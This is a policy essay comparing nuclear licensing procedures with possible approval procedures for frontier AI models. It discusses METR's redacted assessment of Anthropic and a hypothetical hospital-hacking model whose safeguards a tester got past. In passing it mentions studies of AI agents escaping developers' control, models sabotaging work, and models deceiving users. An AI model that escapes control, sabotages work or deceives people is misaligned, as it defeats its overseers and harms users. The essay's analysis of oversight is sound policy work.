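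The Commission issued a partial ruling on October 29, dealt with the remaining documents on November 28, and ruled on the structural report on December 3. It published all three rulings, which set out the measures it "would and would not take to protect information". The wording suggests the company didn't get everything it asked for. The main decision lists the rulings in its passage on confidentiality but doesn't repeat what each one protected, so a reader has to open all three to find out.

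The company made the last request more than three weeks after the deadline for written interventions. The request concerned a building that intervenors were worried about because an aircraft might hit the spent fuel pool inside. Even if the Commission had released the whole report, an engineer could not have used it in a submission filed on time.

Canadian courts have a stricter test for secrecy, which the Supreme Court set out in another reactor case, *Sierra Club of Canada v. Canada* (2002). Whoever wants secrecy must show that publication would seriously threaten an important interest, that no milder measure would work, and that the benefits of secrecy outweigh the harm to open proceedings. A company must show an interest wider than its own lost business, such as the general value of keeping confidentiality agreements. The Sierra Club could read the protected documents in its case but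 not pass them on.

At Darlington, the regulator's staff withheld two of their nine submissions from the public in full because they contained *prescribed information*, a legal category that includes security arrangements at nuclear plants. The Commission's decision has about 11 pages on the reactor's physical design and about one on security. Some of the missing detail is presumably in the withheld submissions. Few people would want the guards' positions published, but readers have to trust the Commission much more on security than on design.

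### Protective orders in the United States

An American company that wants to keep technical information secret asks the NRC to withhold it and gives its reasons in a sworn statement. It normally also files a public version. Once a group is admitted as a party, it can ask the licensing board for a protective order that lets its representatives read the full version.

In the flood example, the public version might give the expected water height but leave out the model that produced it. The group's lawyer and hydrologist would sign an agreement to use the model only for the case. The hydrologist could then run it with a dam failure included and file the results under seal. Someone who only comments on an application can't do this, however expert they are.

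The NRC's hearing notices have also long let a would-be party request a particular sensitive document to write a contention. The request is usually due within ten days of the notice, and the requester must show that they probably have standing and need the document. That is very little time for a local group that has only just heard about the application.

*Safeguards information* is harder to get. It covers a plant's protection against attack, such as its security plans and alarm systems. It isn't classified, but a reader must have a "need to know" it and pass a background check, including fingerprinting and an FBI criminal records check. Even after a group is admitted as a party, its expert must need the particular document to argue the group's contention.

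The main drawback is that the group can't tell its neighbours what it found. If the hydrologist uses the secret model to persuade the judges, the published ruling may have to leave out the most important numbers. The neighbours then have to trust the group as well as the regulator. This is still better than trusting the regulator alone, because the two have opposing interests.

A security label can also hide a safety problem. In 2012 the NRC released a heavily redacted study of what would happen to reactors if upstream dams failed. Richard Perkins, the NRC engineer who led the study, complained to the agency's inspector general that staff had labelled safety information as security information to conceal it from the public. Caution had a plausible security reason, since a terrorist might attack a dam upstream of a reactor. But residents below the dam also had good reason to want the study,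 and a party with a relevant contention would have had a better chance of seeing it than they had.

### What a reader can check in the published findings

A regulator can make up for some of the evidence outsiders can't see by publishing findings that explain what it relied on and what it still doubts. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published a separate report on each technical topic in its BWRX-300 assessment, along with its *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025).

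For pipe breaks that the reactor's valves can't close off, a reader can see what ONR found lacking, read the company's plan to fix it, and later check whether the company did the work. Checking how much water the reactor would lose, or how hot the fuel would get, requires the company's own analysis, which may be redacted.

Some of ONR's other criticisms are easy to check. For example, ONR noticed that the safety case sometimes cites American requirements without explaining why they apply in other countries, and anyone can look for this in the published chapters. Where the design was the same as or very similar to the UK ABWR, a related reactor, ONR relied on its earlier assessment of that reactor instead of repeating the work. Those subjects are harder to check because the reader has to go back to reports from 2017 or before.

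The Canadian decision on Darlington makes the argument easier to follow. For the two shutdown systems, it sets out the objection, the company's reply and the staff's partial agreement with the objectors. But a reader would need the reliability analysis to judge whether the staff were right that both drives are very unlikely to fail.

The British documents are more useful for finding gaps in the evidence, and the Canadian decision is more useful for seeing how the regulator dealt with a dispute. Neither lets a reader redo the analysis. A party to an American hearing has a better chance of doing that, but only on the point it got admitted.

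### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI developers have started to give outside evaluators private access to their evidence, but they still control what the evaluators can publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent part of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test them.

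*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and researchers, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the old one. They also thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

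According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

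Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the same grounds and acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and thought the redactions left readers relying too heavily on METR's judgement.

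METR's concern is serious because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. The published benchmark analysis shows how much results can depend on interpretation. METR's main estimate was that scores had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Outside statisticians can debate those assumptions, but they can't examine the evidence that Anthropic removed, where a second opinion would be most useful.

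Lawmakers could not see the redacted material either. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

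### Whether Anthropic's reason is good enough

Anthropic's claim that publication would speed up other developers is partly a claim about public safety. If companies are already building AI too fast, a method that helps all of them go faster could harm people who have never used their products. Export controls on nuclear information have a similar purpose, which is to stop other countries from learning how to build dangerous things. If Anthropic only wanted to protect its lead over competitors, its argument would look weak under the test in the *Sierra Club* case.

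Governments write the export control lists, but Anthropic decided for itself which research details were too dangerous to share. Anthropic would also lose money if competitors learned those details. Its judgement may still be right, but these are good reasons for someone else to review it. The reviewer could read the redacted passages in private and release any that were not too dangerous to share.

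Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving her personal view, some weeks before METR published its assessment. She argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether people could lose control of an AI system, so an evaluator's verdict is worth little unless other scientists can see how the evaluator reached it. She adds that publication would make it easier to tell a tough evaluator from a lenient one that a company chose to get an easy report.

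Cotra also wants competitors to see enough detail in the evidence to copy one another's safety methods and find out whether they work. This conflicts with Anthropic's argument. A detailed account of how a company trains its models to behave well could help a rival make its own models safer, but might also help it train more capable ones. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

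Private access can still correct a misleading public account. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version alone would have had little reason to suspect this.

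Assessments don't always need such heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026 METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape the companies' control. The information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was not important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions the report noted. That subject probably depended less on companies' training secrets. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, so METR could see what the public would miss.

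### Which AI evidence could be public

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A lot of useful evidence falls into neither category, and much of the rest could be published in part or after a delay.

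| Evidence about a model | Main reason to hide it | What the public could still have |
|---|---|---|
| A working attack on software that its owners have not fixed | Dangerous | The fact that the test succeeded, and the details after the repair |
| Detailed questions and answers from a test on biological weapons | Dangerous | The general subjects, the score and how human experts did |
| A way around the safeguards that still works | Dangerous | How long testers took to find it and how much harm it allowed |
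| Training methods and the amount of computing power | Commercial, though it might also speed up other developers | An independent evaluator's summary, or a broad range |
| Scores of unreleased models on ordinary benchmarks | Mostly commercial | The overall trend, and the scores once the model is released |
| Who tested the model, for how long and with what access | Neither | All of it, except the names of people who might be at risk |
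| Requests that the developer refused, and disagreements among the evaluators | Usually neither | A list, with any dangerous details removed |

The last two rows usually get too little attention. If evaluators had only four days with a model, or could not test it with its safeguards removed, readers should trust a reassuring result less. A developer can disclose these testing conditions without helping a competitor or an attacker.

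Secrets about AI models should also expire sooner than secrets about reactors. The BWRX-300 is designed to run for 60 years, so a clever valve design or the plan of the building could be worth protecting for decades. An AI developer may replace a model within months, after which the old model's benchmark scores are of little use to a competitor. Training methods can stay valuable for longer, because developers reuse them in the next model. A developer could agree with its evaluators on a date for publishing each redacted item, and have to give a new reason for any further delay. Publication would come too late to influence that model's release, but other researchers could use the published items to check the evaluators' judgement.

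## How each procedure would handle a frontier AI model

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, a developer asks a government to approve a new AI model for public release. In tests on copies of ten hospitals' computer networks, the model broke into four with its safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, it refused to help until one tester found a way around them after 30 hours. The developer wants to sell access over the internet and keep the weights on its own computers. Suppose also that the law requires approval, and that the government has copied one of the three nuclear procedures without adapting it.

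### The British procedure

In Step 1 the developer would file an outline of the model, its planned release and its main safety claims, for example that criminals could not use it to break into a hospital's computers. In GDA, ONR expects a reactor vendor to define a "generic site envelope", a set of assumed conditions such as the size of the nearby population and the worst weather. An AI developer could instead list who would get access, which tools the model could use and how many copies could run at once. The arguments for the safety claims would follow in Step 2, and the rest of the evidence in Step 3.

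ONR's rules about what it will assess would work well for AI models. It won't assess a safety system by itself, because it can't judge the system without the rest of the plant. An AI regulator should likewise refuse to approve a model's safeguards without testing the model itself. ONR also won't give a design full acceptance if the vendor submits one reactor module and leaves out how several modules would affect each other. A developer would leave a similar gap if it tested a single copy of its model but planned to let hundreds of copies work together.

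Anyone could comment from the start of Step 2. A hospital's head of computer security might ask whether the tests included old scanners that no longer get software updates. The developer would aim to answer within 30 days. The regulator's specialists would see the exchange and could ask for a new test, but the hospital couldn't force them to. The public would get the developer's redacted submissions, the regulator's reports and a list of any serious shortfalls.

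The regulator could accept the model, accept it provisionally with a list of problems to fix, or refuse it. Even after full acceptance, the developer would need a licence to release the model, because GDA gives no legal permission.

The three steps normally take 48 months, which puts the decision at about March 1, 2031. Comments would close around November 1, 2030, because ONR sets the deadline about four months before Step 3 ends. If the regulator met the new British target of two years for Steps 2 and 3, the decision would come in March 2030.

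### The Canadian procedure

Under the Canadian procedure, the developer would file a full application, and the regulator's staff would review it before the tribunal announced a hearing. At Darlington, almost 20 months passed between the application and the hearing notice. To be generous to the Canadian approach, suppose the staff have already finished their review and the notice goes out on March 1.

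According to the dates in the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's decision, the deadline for interventions on Darlington came 130 days after the notice, and the decision came 281 days after the notice. At that pace, outsiders would have until July 9, 2027, to intervene, and the decision would come on December 7.

A hospital association or a computer scientist with relevant expertise could intervene, and either might get participant funding. The tribunal's members would ask most of the questions. One of them might ask the developer why it considers 30 hours of resistance good enough, then ask the staff whether they had repeated the test. The tribunal would broadcast the hearing, except for sessions about how the tester got around the safeguards, and publish the reasons for its decision.

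Hold points would be the most useful part of the decision. The tribunal could let the developer release the model first to hospital security teams, then to businesses that had passed a background check, and later to everyone. Sexton proposes a similar tiered release, in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model first. If the tribunal followed Darlington, though, its staff could approve each wider release without another hearing.

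The tribunal could also require a financial guarantee in advance. OPG had to provide one of C$167,180,000 to cover the cost of clearing the Darlington site if the project stopped during construction. An AI developer's guarantee could help hospitals pay to repair their systems after an attack. Setting the amount would be difficult, because the damage from misuse of a model is much harder to estimate reliably than the cost of removing a building.

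### The American procedure

The agency would publish a notice, and a hospital would have 60 days, until April 30, to ask for a hearing. The hospital would need standing and at least one admissible contention. A bare claim that the model is dangerous would fail. A better contention would be that the 30-hour result is misleading because the tester had never worked with hospital software. The hospital would support this with a statement from an expert explaining how an experienced attacker would proceed.

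If the judges admitted the contention, the hospital's expert could read the test records under a protective order. The judges would question both sides' experts and rule on whether the test supported the developer's claim. If they found that it didn't, the developer would have to improve the safeguards or produce better evidence before release. The public would see the ruling and edited versions of the filings. The judges would address biological weapons only if someone had raised a contention about them.

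On the NRC's Standard track, the hearing would finish 262 days after the notice, on November 18, 2027. Everyone would know this date from the start, because the NRC must now include a "Standard Hearing Completion Date" in its hearing notices, Newsroom America reports. The simplest cases should take about six months, but a model that can hack into hospitals would be unlikely to count as one of them.

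### The calendar compared with AI releases

| Procedure | What starts the clock on March 1, 2027 | Last day for outsiders to comment or file | Decision or end of hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British design assessment | Start of Step 1 | About November 1, 2030 | About March 1, 2031 |
| Canadian hearing at Darlington's pace | Notice, after most of the staff's review | July 9, 2027 | December 7, 2027 |
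| American hearing, Standard track | Notice, with the staff's review still under way | April 30, 2027 | November 18, 2027 |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about five months later. At that pace, the developer in the example would have a replacement ready around August 1, 2027, before the Canadian or American procedure had finished with the original model. By the end of a British assessment, the developer could have trained nine replacements. One pair of releases is weak evidence of a typical pace, and the version numbers don't show how much the models differ, but Sexton says that developers release frontier models every few months.

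A slow procedure could still allow as many models, because applications can overlap. A developer could release a model every five months, each nine months late. An American-style agency would be reviewing about two of its models at any time, and a British-style one about ten. Meanwhile, the developer would hold a growing stock of unreleased models that thieves might want, and people abroad might already be using a competitor's equivalent.

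A delay also takes up a larger share of a model's commercial life than of a reactor's. A model delayed by nine months may lose most of its commercial value, even though some customers keep using old models after a new one appears.

### A model has no neighbours

The NRC's 50-mile presumption works because a reactor accident would do the most harm nearby. The Canadian regulator's staff also relied on distance in September 2024, when they posted an information card about the Darlington application to homes and businesses within ten kilometres of the site. An AI regulator could not use distance in this way, because the hospital most at risk from the model might be in another country and might never have heard of the developer.

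The standing requirement would exclude almost nobody if having a computer were enough to meet it, and almost everybody if it required proof that an attacker would probably choose a particular hospital. The NRC's reforms do not solve this problem, because the March proposal, according to Pillsbury, did not materially change the tests for standing and contentions.

A workable rule might give standing to organisations that run the kind of system the model attacked in tests. In the example, that would cover hospitals and their software suppliers. It would leave out individual patients, but an association representing them could qualify. The Canadian rule, under which expertise is enough, would work better for biological risks, because anyone might become ill.

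Neither rule solves the problem of foreign victims, though nuclear regulators have dealt with part of it by cooperating. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British, American and Canadian regulators coordinate their work on the BWRX-300 in a group with the reactor's designer and two future operators. Poland, where the designer also hopes to build, has observers in the group. An AI regulator could invite foreign testing institutes in the same way, but this would give a say to governments and not to the hospitals or patients in those countries.

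### Freezing a version

British regulators assessed a frozen version of the BWRX-300 while its designer kept developing the reactor. In that version, the control and electrical systems dated from several months after the rest. The construction application for Darlington began with an earlier version, and Canadian staff kept up with later changes to the design.

A model is easier to freeze than a reactor in one respect, because the developer can store an exact copy of the weights and later prove that nobody has altered it. But the weights are only part of what people use, which is one reason Carpenter has difficulty defining the product. The regulator could partly address this by freezing the weights, safeguards, instructions and tools together, and treating a change to any of them as a change to the approved product.

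A frozen version would also have to be worth approving. Regulators can assess an early version of a reactor because the company will build something similar years later, but an AI developer might abandon the frozen version halfway through the assessment. A model's risk can also rise even if the model doesn't change, since someone may find a new way around its safeguards soon after approval.

ONR's design acceptance lasts ten years, but an approval for an AI model might reasonably last six months. Sexton wants decisions about releasing or blocking a model to be time-bound and reversible as far as possible. A decision to release is hard to reverse if the developer has published the weights, because people will have made copies.

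### Standards for the decision

ONR judges a reactor against published safety assessment principles, which it has compared with international standards. Inspectors also have detailed guides to applying the principles. A vendor and its critics can see from the principles which issues they need to argue about, although the principles are not a checklist. AI regulators have no settled equivalent. Nobody has established, for example, how many hours a model's safeguards should withstand attack by a skilled tester.

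This gap would affect the American procedure most. A contention must concern something the agency has to decide. If no rule sets how strong the safeguards must be, the hospital can't show that the developer has fallen short, and the judges have no standard for assessing the test. The Canadian requirement of "adequate provision" could work with less detailed standards, but it would also leave more room for arbitrary decisions, because two panels might have very different views of what is adequate for a hospital.

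Reactor safety is also a misleading comparison because much of it concerns equipment failures and accidents, whose frequency engineers can estimate. A criminal who uses an AI model will look for its weakest point and try again after failing. Nuclear regulators face the same difficulty with sabotage. ONR says that an "intelligent adversary" cannot be estimated numerically in the way many safety risks can, so it does not apply the "as low as reasonably practicable" test to security. The government decides what threat a plant must withstand, and ONR judges whether the protection is good enough.

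Nuclear security is therefore a closer precedent than reactor safety for cyber and biological misuse. The government could decide what kind of attacker a model has to resist, such as a small criminal group working for a month, and publish a general description that outsiders could dispute. But nuclear security is the part of reactor regulation with the least public participation, so copying it closely would leave out much of what makes these procedures worth studying.

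### Starting before training ends

One way to save time is to do the equivalent of GDA's Step 1 while the developer is still planning or training the model. Months before release, the developer could file its forecasts of the model's capabilities, the tests it will run, and the results that would make it stop.

Mark and Scher expect approval regulation to require a safety case for release before development begins. *Certified Safe*, the aircraft-based proposal, would also have the regulator authorise the training run and agree on tests along the way. Neither proposal depends on outsiders taking part, but the planning stage is a good time to involve them. A test plan contains fewer dangerous details than test results, and the hospital's question about old scanners takes little work to address before anyone has run the tests.

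The forecasts could be wrong. A developer might expect its model to be poor at attacking hospitals, plan only a few simple tests, and then find that the model is good at it. Regulators can also become attached to a product they have helped to shape. ONR tries to avoid this by refusing to assess a design so immature that it might be drawn into the vendor's design process. An AI regulator could discuss what evidence it would need, but should leave the training methods to the developer.

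### Approving a family of models

The regulator could also approve one safety case for a family of similar models, then check only that each new model belongs to the family. The nuclear industry has several versions of this idea. GDA lets a company reuse one assessment at several sites, and President Trump's 2025 order called for a process for "high-volume licensing of microreactors and modular reactors", according to the NRC's March proposal.

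OPG prepared its environmental assessment for a plant of up to 4,800 megawatts at Darlington before anyone had chosen a reactor. It therefore based the assessment on a "plant parameter envelope", a set of limits wide enough to cover several possible designs.

An AI envelope might set maximum scores on tests of hacking and biological knowledge, a minimum standard for safeguards, and a limit on how long the model could work without human supervision. A new model within all the limits could get a quick decision. A model that exceeded one, for example by breaking into eight hospitals in a hacking test where the limit was four, would need a full review.

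Regulators can write an envelope only for things they know how to measure. Reactors with the same power output and cooling needs will put similar demands on a lake, but models with the same hacking score may differ in ways nobody tested, such as how readily they deceive their users. The regulator would therefore need to run some unannounced tests on every model in the family, and the approval should expire after a year or so even if no model had exceeded a limit.

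The Commission's ruling that the old Darlington assessment still applied also came more than two years after OPG chose the BWRX-300. Asking whether an AI model fits an earlier approval would save time only if the regulator had to answer quickly.

### Reviewing small updates

Developers change their models too often for a regulator to review every change in full. Under GDA, ONR already expects a vendor to classify each proposed design change by its possible effect on safety and security, to have committees oversee the classification, and to alert ONR to the more significant changes. The NRC's Expedited track serves a similar purpose.

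An AI developer might simply log a correction to the model's spelling, notify the regulator before adding a new language, and ask permission before weakening a safeguard or letting the model control other computers. Outsiders could read a public version of the log. If customers noticed that the model now helped with something it used to refuse, they could check whether the developer had reported a change.

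A developer would have an incentive to call important changes minor. The regulator could re-examine a random sample of the changes called minor and, if it found a serious misclassification, make the developer submit every change for a few months. It would also have to watch for small changes that add up. Ten updates might each make the model slightly more likely to answer questions about hospital networks, and nobody would have reviewed the total effect. Comparing each update with the last approved version, rather than the previous week's, would catch some of these cumulative changes.

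A regulator might have to withdraw an approval after a bad update. Mark and Scher advise specifying what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Otherwise the developer could spend months arguing in court over whether it had a right to keep the approval.

### Paying and choosing outside reviewers

A standing pool of outside reviewers could deal with the shortage of time, the lack of money and the need for secrecy. The government would give them security clearance in advance, pay them to study each model, and let them publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. This would combine Canada's participant funding with the access that parties get under American protective orders. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federal research centres is similar, but those centres would review the government's standards rather than individual models.

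If four reviewers each spent three weeks full-time on the hospital example, their 450 hours would cost about C$151,000 at the Canadian nuclear regulator's rate of C$335 an hour. That is less than the grants for the Darlington hearing. Twelve such reviews a year would cost about C$1.8 million. A real pool would cost more, because its members would need secure offices, computing power and paid time to keep their skills up between reviews, but still far less than the US$100 million a year that Sexton wants for CAISI.

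Developers should probably pay reviewers, but not directly, given Sexton's worry about auditors who depend on AI companies for their income. ONR partly solves this problem with its contractors, since the reactor company pays them but does not choose them. For AI, a levy on all developers would be better, since no reviewer's income would depend on a single company. Taxpayers could pay instead, but then a government that disliked the reviewers' findings could cut their budget.

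Choosing the reviewers is harder than paying them. A committee independent of the regulator could appoint a pool of reviewers for fixed terms from people nominated by universities, hospitals, civil-society groups and developers. For each model, the committee could draw names by lot from those in the pool with suitable skills and no conflict of interest. The chosen reviewers would have to disclose their recent income and could not work for the model's developer for, say, two years afterwards. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the best candidates, since most experts on frontier models work for AI companies. Letting former employees review any company's models except their old employer's might be a tolerable compromise.

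Opponents of AI could also try to capture the pool. Someone who thinks that no frontier model should ever be released might object to every application. Excluding people for that view would be wrong, because they may look harder for faults than anyone else. Instead, reviewers should tie each objection to a claim in the safety case and say what evidence would settle it. Any reviewer should be able to publish a dissent, but not to block a release alone.

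The agency that grants security clearance could also keep out reviewers who had embarrassed the government, so candidates would need a way to appeal to someone outside that agency. Even then, the public would have to trust reviewers who had seen evidence they could not share. People without clearance should therefore still be able to comment on the published material.

### A short hearing on the disputed points

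The American practice of limiting a hearing to specific disputes would suit AI well. In the example, the judges would hear two experts disagree about whether a 30-hour test by an inexperienced tester supported the developer's claim, and would then rule on that question. Nobody would need to spend time on the model's spelling, its training data or its effect on jobs.

The NRC's reforms suggest how to shorten such a hearing. According to the American Nuclear Society's article *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines*, NRC staff expected to save at least six weeks by shortening the period for hearing requests and contentions. They expected to save a year or more by removing the wait between that period and the evidentiary hearing, a change that would harm nobody's case.

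An AI regulator could hold its hearing while its own tests were still running. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now allows roughly four months for evidence, which is nearly the whole interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so a hearing on an AI model would have to last days. The NRC also proposed to fit the procedure to the kind of challenge instead of always requiring a formal one. A dispute over how to interpret one test might need only two written statements and an afternoon of questions. A dispute over whether the developer had hidden a bad result would need documents and witnesses, and rushing it would be unfair to both sides.

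Very short deadlines favour whoever already has the evidence, which is usually the developer. The hospital's expert might need two weeks just to learn how the test worked. If the developer hands over its records late, the regulator should extend the deadline and delay the release by the same number of days.

### A combined timetable

These parts would work best together if the developer began before the model existed. Suppose it plans to release the replacement model on August 1, 2027. On March 1 it files a safety case for the whole model family and a plan for testing the new model.

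| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The developer publishes the forecasts and test plan, with dangerous details removed | Anyone can send comments to the regulator until April 15 |
| May 1 | The regulator publishes the final tests, the limits and its replies to the main comments | The regulator's specialists |
| June 15 | Training ends and private testing begins | The regulator and four reviewers from the pool |
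| July 5 | Deadline for specific objections | The reviewers, and organisations with standing |
| July 15–17 | Hearing on the disputed points, partly in private | Judges question both sides' experts |
| August 1 | The regulator publishes written findings and permits or refuses a first release | Hospital security teams get access first |
| September 1 | Earliest date for public release | The reviewers report on any problems since August 1 |

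The regulator would reach its first decision 47 days after training ended, 17 days longer than the 30 days in the 2026 executive order. Public release would come a month after that decision. These dates are guesses, since nobody has run such a procedure. To meet them for several developers at once, a regulator would need far more staff than CAISI has now.

The weakest part is the 20 days between June 15 and July 5, when the reviewers have to find out what is wrong with the model. They would know the test plan well by then, but neither the plan nor the public comments would have covered an ability that nobody had forecast in March. In exceptional cases, ONR can agree to extend a step for a limited time so that its assessment remains meaningful. An AI regulator would need the power to extend a step without the developer's agreement, even if the developer had already announced the release date.
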